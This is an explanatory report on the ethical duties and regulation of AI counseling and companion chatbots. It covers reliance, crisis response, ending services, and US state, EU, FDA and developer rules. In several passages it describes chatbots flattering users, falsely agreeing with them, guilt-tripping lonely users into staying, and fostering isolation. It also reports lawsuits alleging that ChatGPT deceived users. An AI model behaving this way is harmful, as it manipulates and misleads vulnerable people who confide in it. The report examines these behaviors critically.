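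One difficulty is that people often have to come back to benefit, as they do with any course of exercises. A company can remind users about an exercise they chose to do, but pleading with them not to leave is different. One test is whether the company would still send the message if it lost nothing when the user left. Lange's rule may also be difficult for commercial developers to follow, because current methods don't easily separate engagement from the rest of what a model learns. A flat subscription fee doesn't remove the incentive to keep users, since the company still loses money when a user recovers and cancels.

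The duty to disagree when there is good reason follows from honesty and the duty to act in the user's interest. Noddings, too, says that caring doesn't mean always approving of what someone wants. However, Lange's own theory limits how developers can correct an overly agreeable chatbot. In one of Lange's examples, a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more, announces the change and accepts a loss of business. Lange thinks this is wrong even if the developer is right about what is good for users, because the users never authorized the developer to decide that for them.

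Someone who likes a gentle chatbot hasn't asked it to call a bad plan good, so developers can correct that kind of false agreement without the user's permission. They can still let users choose how blunt the chatbot is and how often it offers unrequested criticism.

An AI counselor has a duty to support users' outside relationships and independence, because relying heavily on it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. It can help someone prepare for a difficult conversation with a brother, or let them try an exercise before it offers help. But some people have no friends nearby, or have relatives who hurt them, and cheerful advice to reach out would be insulting. Others have a chronic illness and will always need some support. The counselor should help people with the relationships and skills they want, and not treat every continuing user as a failure.

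When someone is in danger, the counselor should help them reach a person who can act. Goodin makes a similar point in *Professional Responsibilities*, arguing that professionals can usually choose their clients but must respond in an emergency. Users might hide suicidal thoughts if they expect any mention of them to end the conversation or bring the police. A chatbot can reduce that risk by asking calmly what is happening, explaining what it can and can't do, and continuing to talk while the person contacts someone. Companies also need to look for harm that builds slowly, such as a user's growing belief in a delusion. Lange argues that a company is already at fault if it could detect such patterns and doesn't try.

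That duty conflicts with confidentiality, since a company can't look for harm in conversations without examining them in some way. Lange acknowledges that this monitoring gives the company more power over its users. A company may choose a design that limits monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. Outsiders could tell these motives apart only if the company recorded its reasons and let someone independent review them. At the least, a company could tell users what it examines and why, and not use what they confide for advertising.

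### Ending the relationship properly

In Lange's view, a company doesn't have to run a counselor forever, but it shouldn't imply continuity it can't guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for how to stop. The term AI-DICE refers to the distress, grief or anxiety that people may feel when an AI mental health program suddenly ends or gets worse. An update that changes a program's personality can cause these effects even if the program remains available. The proposal distinguishes four scenarios by whether the developer planned the change and whether users had time to prepare.

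| Scenario | Planned? | Do users get notice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided offboarding | Yes | Yes | The program has an end date and gradually reduces its support |
| Silent discontinuation | Yes | No | An update changes how the chatbot responds without warning |
| Emergency offboarding | No | Some | A security problem forces a shutdown at short notice |
| Abrupt loss | No | No | The company becomes insolvent and its servers go offline |

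If there is time, Kelly and colleagues recommend an approach called "scaffold then fade." The program gives a lot of support at first, then leaves more of the work to the user. Someone who used to go through every gloomy thought with the chatbot might start handling most of them alone and discuss only the difficult ones. As the end approaches, the program reminds the user of the end date, replies less often and helps them choose other sources of support. Users should be able to adjust the pace. Those at higher risk, such as people with suicidal thoughts, should get a longer taper, an earlier referral and, where possible, contact with a person.

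If there is no time to taper, the program should at least give users a proper ending. Kelly and colleagues suggest a message that acknowledges the user's reliance, treats distress as a reasonable response and explains why the service is ending. The program then sums up what the user has achieved, helps them write a coping plan and lists other places to get help. Users should also be able to download their conversations and a short summary. All this needs to work automatically, because many people use such programs where no clinician is available to help with the ending.

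These steps are modeled on the end of ordinary therapy. Kelly and colleagues cite interviews in which clients felt prepared when they and their counselor had agreed to stop, but were more often disappointed and worried when the counselor had forced the ending. A company's decision to close an app resembles a forced ending, even if the company sends a kind closing message, because the users had no part in the decision.

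Telling people at the start that the program will end could make them less willing to engage with it. Kelly and colleagues accept this, but note that fewer clients drop out of time-limited therapy than out of open-ended therapy. That is only mildly reassuring, since the clients and therapies may have differed in other ways.

Continued access may be better than even the best ending, as Kelly and colleagues also say. Tapering makes sense when a program has a fixed end or the user wants to depend on it less. A company that rationed replies to someone who still needed them, in case it closed one day, would cause the harm it was trying to prevent. Nobody has yet validated the framework, so researchers should test whether tapering reduces distress before developers make it standard. Advance notice of a closure, downloads and a list of other services are easier to justify now, because they take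 nothing away from users. A company would have to prepare them beforehand, since it may have no staff or money left when it fails.

### A user who returns every night

Suppose a woman has talked to a general-purpose chatbot every night for three months, mostly about a breakup and a job she dislikes. One night she writes that it is easier than her friends because it doesn't need anything from her. Nothing she has written suggests she is in danger.

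A chatbot replying warmly but passively would thank her for her trust, promise always to be there and ask what is on her mind tonight. She would probably like the reply. But the chatbot can't keep that promise if the company changes or withdraws the service, and the reply treats her remark about her friends as a compliment. If she has been avoiding them, that makes it a little easier for her to keep doing so.

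The chatbot could brusquely tell her that an AI can't replace human relationships and give her the number of a helpline. But she hasn't said that it can, and she isn't in crisis. She might conclude that she has asked for too much again, which may be the feeling that keeps her from calling her friends. If she then stops confiding in the chatbot, it will also be less likely to notice if she gets worse.

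A reply that meets the duties might be, "I can see why it's a relief that you don't have to look after me. Your friends do need things from you, but they can also come to your door, which I can't do. Has one of them seemed tired of listening, or do you worry that they might be?"

This reply accepts that the ease is real, is honest about what the chatbot can't do, and asks something only she can answer. If a friend did complain, the chatbot could help her plan an evening that is partly about the friend's life. If she is only guessing, she might tell one friend one thing and see what happens. She might also answer that she saw them all on Saturday and likes to unwind this way, in which case the chatbot should drop the subject. But if she has stopped answering their messages or can't sleep without these conversations, it has good reason to suggest a therapist and help her find one.

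The chatbot shouldn't repeat the question every night, and it should let her leave when she says good night. The company also has to support this behavior in training. If it rewards the model for bringing her back, later versions are likely to sound more like the warm but passive reply.

### Paternalism and the user's choice

A user may think about her friends and still prefer the chatbot. She is an adult, and it would be disrespectful to keep correcting her. Lange makes the general point that people who sign up for an assistant haven't agreed to its developer's idea of a good life.

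But a choice can be hers and still reflect a lack of alternatives, as Vecchione and colleagues argue about people who keep using chatbots despite their own misgivings. Her nightly visits therefore don't show that she is getting what she wants most. This is a reason to make other options easier, for example by helping her find a cheaper clinic or write to a friend. Taking the chatbot away would leave her with one fewer option.

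It is harder to decide what to do when the problem affects the preference itself. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may sincerely want the reassurance that keeps their doubts going. Lange concedes that somebody has to judge whether a user can't see a problem or wants something the developer disapproves of, and suggests that independent reviewers check the developer's judgment. Sometimes the user can decide in advance instead. When they are calm, perhaps with a therapist, they could ask the chatbot to stop giving reassurance after the first answer. If it declines at 1 a.m., it is following their own instruction, which they can change the next day.

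## What laws, professional bodies and developers now require

Few of the duties owed to users are legally binding, and in the United States most of the binding ones come from state law. In *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, Moen (2026) counted 18 laws in 16 states and no federal statute as of late October 2026. Six of the laws deal with AI therapy and twelve with companion chatbots, a category that may include general-purpose chatbots.

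### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states", and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. They need a client's written consent to use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A state department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

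It's unclear how far the Illinois act reaches general-purpose chatbots. The act defines therapy to include any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health, which could cover a lot of what people ask ChatGPT to do. But it exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and a company that never calls its chatbot a therapist can argue that it isn't offering therapy.

Since July 2025, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has barred AI providers from stating or implying that a system can provide professional mental health care, and from letting it call itself a therapist, counselor or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI only for administrative work, and public schools may not use it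 to do a counselor's mental health work.

Because Nevada's law uses the words "specifically programmed", a company that trains and tests its chatbot specifically for mental health, as Van Swearingen and colleagues recommend, is more likely to break it than a company whose general-purpose chatbot people happen to confide in.

Utah permits but regulates mental health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) cover generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can treat or help manage a mental health condition. Programs that only give scripted output are exempt. A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type, and may share health information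 only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. The state can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation.

Chatbot suppliers in Utah may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise or to tailor an advertisement, but they may use them to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. The law leaves room for the conflict of interest that worries Lange, because a company could apparently offer a paid upgrade when someone's messages show they are most upset, as long as it didn't also use those messages to customize the offer.

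The most demanding part of Utah's law is optional. If regulators accuse a supplier of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct, it can defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe, among other things, how the supplier:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
- tests that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
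- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

These conditions come closer to a fiduciary duty than anything in the Illinois or Nevada statutes, but a supplier has to meet them only if it wants the defense.

Three more states followed in 2026. In June, according to Moen, Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version. Tennessee's law, in force since July, bars companies only from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

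### State laws on companion chatbots

Companion chatbot laws cover programs that aren't sold as counselors but that people may use as counselors. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, applies to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law seems to cover general-purpose chatbots that remember their users, because its main exception is for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

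California requires chatbot operators to have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot isn't human and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

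Advocates quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) expected disputes over what would mislead a reasonable person. Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, which has a mental health chatbot called Ebb, told Axios that the law strikes a reasonable balance and might raise standards at other companies.

New York's companion law avoids the dispute by requiring notice for everyone. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required only once a day, but operators must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

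Few users will see a reminder that appears every three hours. Nobody in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues would normally have seen one, though some of the heavy users Vecchione and colleagues studied would have. The notice at the start matters more, but most users already know what it says.

The two kinds of law also conflict on detecting distress. New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, and California requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure them. Illinois prohibits therapists from letting AI detect a client's mental state. Software that flags signs of suicidal thinking between sessions could save a life, but a therapist there would have reason to hesitate before using it.

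Newer laws focus on children. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), companion chatbot operators will need independent child safety audits, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law on October 28 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features for users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Providers must check users' ages, offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification, and delete the age data afterward. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that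 the law also bans chatbots from pretending to be a friend to these users. This goes well beyond disclosure because it restricts the apparent relationship itself. Depending on how regulators read the law, a chatbot might still be able to comfort a 16-year-old after a breakup, but not present itself as a friend.

States can also act under older laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win, companies could be liable for chatbots that harm or deceive users, even where no statute mentions chatbots.

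### The European Union and the FDA

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of all chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 the act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, or that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

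Both bans apply only where the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking for another ten minutes by making them feel guilty about logging off would probably not reach that threshold in one evening. Hundreds of such evenings might cause significant harm, but that is harder to prove. The listed vulnerabilities also do not include loneliness or grief, although both are common reasons for confiding in a chatbot.

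In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies software mainly by what its maker intends it to do. The agency doesn't enforce its medical device rules for low-risk wellness products, which are meant only to support general well-being, for example by helping people relax. If the maker claims that a product treats depression, the product is a medical device, and the maker has to show that it is safe and effective. Two companies could therefore offer nearly identical conversations under very different rules, which gives companies a reason to promise less but not necessarily to change what the chatbot does.

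In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had not yet authorized any, and it doesn't have to follow their advice. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then riskier variations, such as selling it without a prescription. They saw a possible benefit for people who can't get care, but worried that a device might miss suicidal thoughts. They wanted clinicians to stay involved, trials to have suitable comparison groups, and companies to keep monitoring their devices after release.

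### Professional guidance and developers' policies

In the same month, the American Psychological Association published a health advisory on generative chatbots and wellness apps. The association's main advice is not to rely on these tools in place of care from a qualified professional, because most lack good evidence and adequate regulation. It also calls for safeguards against unhealthy dependence, better protection of privacy and vulnerable people, and rigorous trials. The advisory has no legal force, but it directly covers emotional dependence, which the state laws on AI therapy hardly address.

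Developers' policies address reliance more fully than laws or professional rules do. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also avoid flattery and manipulation, never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and point people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

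OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In October 2025, the company added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, under which its models should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The Model Spec also discourages sycophancy.

In the same month, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the previous version.

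The jump from 50 to 97 percent suggests that developers can change this behavior quickly when they try. It is weaker evidence that users are safe, because OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, and ChatGPT now runs on newer models. The score also measures only the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users. A user could stop seeing friends over three months of nightly chats even if every reply about friends met the standard.

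### What the texts cover and what they leave out

The table compares the main laws in force and the two developers' policies. "None" means that the text has no specific rule.

| Text | Disclosure | Crisis response | Limits on manipulation | Reliance | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written consent to AI use on recorded sessions | None | No unlicensed offers of therapy | None | None |
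| Nevada | No claims to be a therapist | State must publicize free or low-cost crisis services | No misleading claims about care | None | None |
| Utah | Before use, after seven days away, and when asked | Only as part of the optional defense | No use of messages to target other products | Only indirectly, through the optional defense | None |
| California, SB 243 | If users would be misled; always for known minors | Published protocol and referral | None | Break reminders for known minors | None |
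| New York, 2025 law | At the start and every three hours | Detection and referral | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Unless obvious | None | Bans harmful manipulation and exploitation | None | None |
| Anthropic's constitution | No denial of being an AI | Referral to emergency services | Bars manipulation and flattery | Support that leaves room for other people | None |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | General duty of honesty | Supportive reply and referral | Discourages sycophancy and manipulation | Respect for real-world ties | None |

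Current requirements cover disclosure and crisis response best, probably because these are the easiest to check. An inspector can see whether a notice appears or whether a message about suicide brings up a hotline number. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot encouraged someone to call a friend, or whether it should have.

From July 2027, chatbot operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but they don't have to find out whether anyone reached help. The number could rise because more users were in danger, because the chatbot had more users, or because it showed the hotline number to anyone who mentioned feeling low. Operators also don't have to keep the conversation going after a referral, which may matter to someone who already fears being a burden.

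Apart from requiring break reminders, the statutes barely address users' reliance on chatbots. In New York, the woman who talks to a chatbot every night about her breakup would get a daily notice that it isn't human, if the companion law covers that chatbot. No state law in the table would prevent the chatbot from encouraging her to prefer it to her friends. Only developers' policies address that, and developers can change them at any time.

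None of the texts in the table requires a company to notify users before it closes or changes a chatbot. Enforcement could itself cause the kind of abrupt loss that Kelly and colleagues describe. Levy reports that the penalties under New York's new law for minors may include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Shutting down a dangerous product may be right, but the young people who depend on it would lose it. Legislators could at least require advance notice where possible and a way to download conversations. An inspector could check for these as easily as for a disclosure notice.

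### Should states ban AI therapy?

California nearly joined the states that restrict AI therapy. According to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026. It would have banned companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. In psychotherapy services, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve AI's therapeutic communication with patients, unless the FDA had cleared the tool for that use and it met federal privacy rules.

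Supporters of a ban stress accountability. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a statement by the state's social workers' association, objects to companies that offer "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. A client harmed by a therapist knows which board to complain to, and the therapist can lose their license, but a chatbot has no license. The word "therapy" also leads people to expect a standard of care, so a company that uses it without meeting that standard encourages people to rely on its product more than they should.

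Supporters can also point to the trials, because the results are uncertain and staff in the Therabot and Kai trials could step in when a user was at risk. An unsupervised product could do worse, and a state might reasonably wait for better evidence before letting companies sell one as treatment.

Opponents reply that waiting can also do harm. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. That description goes beyond what the trials have shown, but the worry about access is fair. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

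Some supporters also have an interest in the outcome. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois act is meant to protect patients and the jobs of behavioral health providers. A California Legislature analysis lists a health workers' union and associations of therapists and psychologists among the sponsors of SB 903. Their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a ban protects patients, but it doesn't make their argument wrong, just as a company's funding doesn't make its trial wrong.

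Whether a ban helps depends mostly on what people do instead. If someone would otherwise see a therapist, keeping them away from an untested chatbot may protect them. But many people who can't get a therapist, or don't want to burden one, will use ChatGPT, which Nevada's ban on purpose-built systems doesn't clearly cover. The ban would then leave them with only the product that hasn't been clinically tested. Researchers could check this by comparing what people use in Illinois and Nevada with what they use in similar states without a ban.

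Restricting claims is easier to defend than banning products. Tennessee's approach stops a company from presenting its chatbot as a professional, but leaves people free to use a chatbot that the company describes honestly. For products that claim to treat an illness, SB 903's exception for FDA-cleared tools was sensible because it would have loosened the restriction as evidence improved. The bill also exempted academic and nonprofit research. The Illinois act has no such exemption, and although it applies only to therapy offered "to the public", researchers planning a trial there would need legal advice first.

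Regulators would still have to decide how safe a chatbot must be. Utah's optional standard compares a chatbot's risks with those of therapy from a licensed therapist, which is the right comparison for someone who can choose between the two. For someone facing a six-month waiting list, the relevant comparison is with six months of no treatment, or of talking to whichever chatbot is already on their phone.
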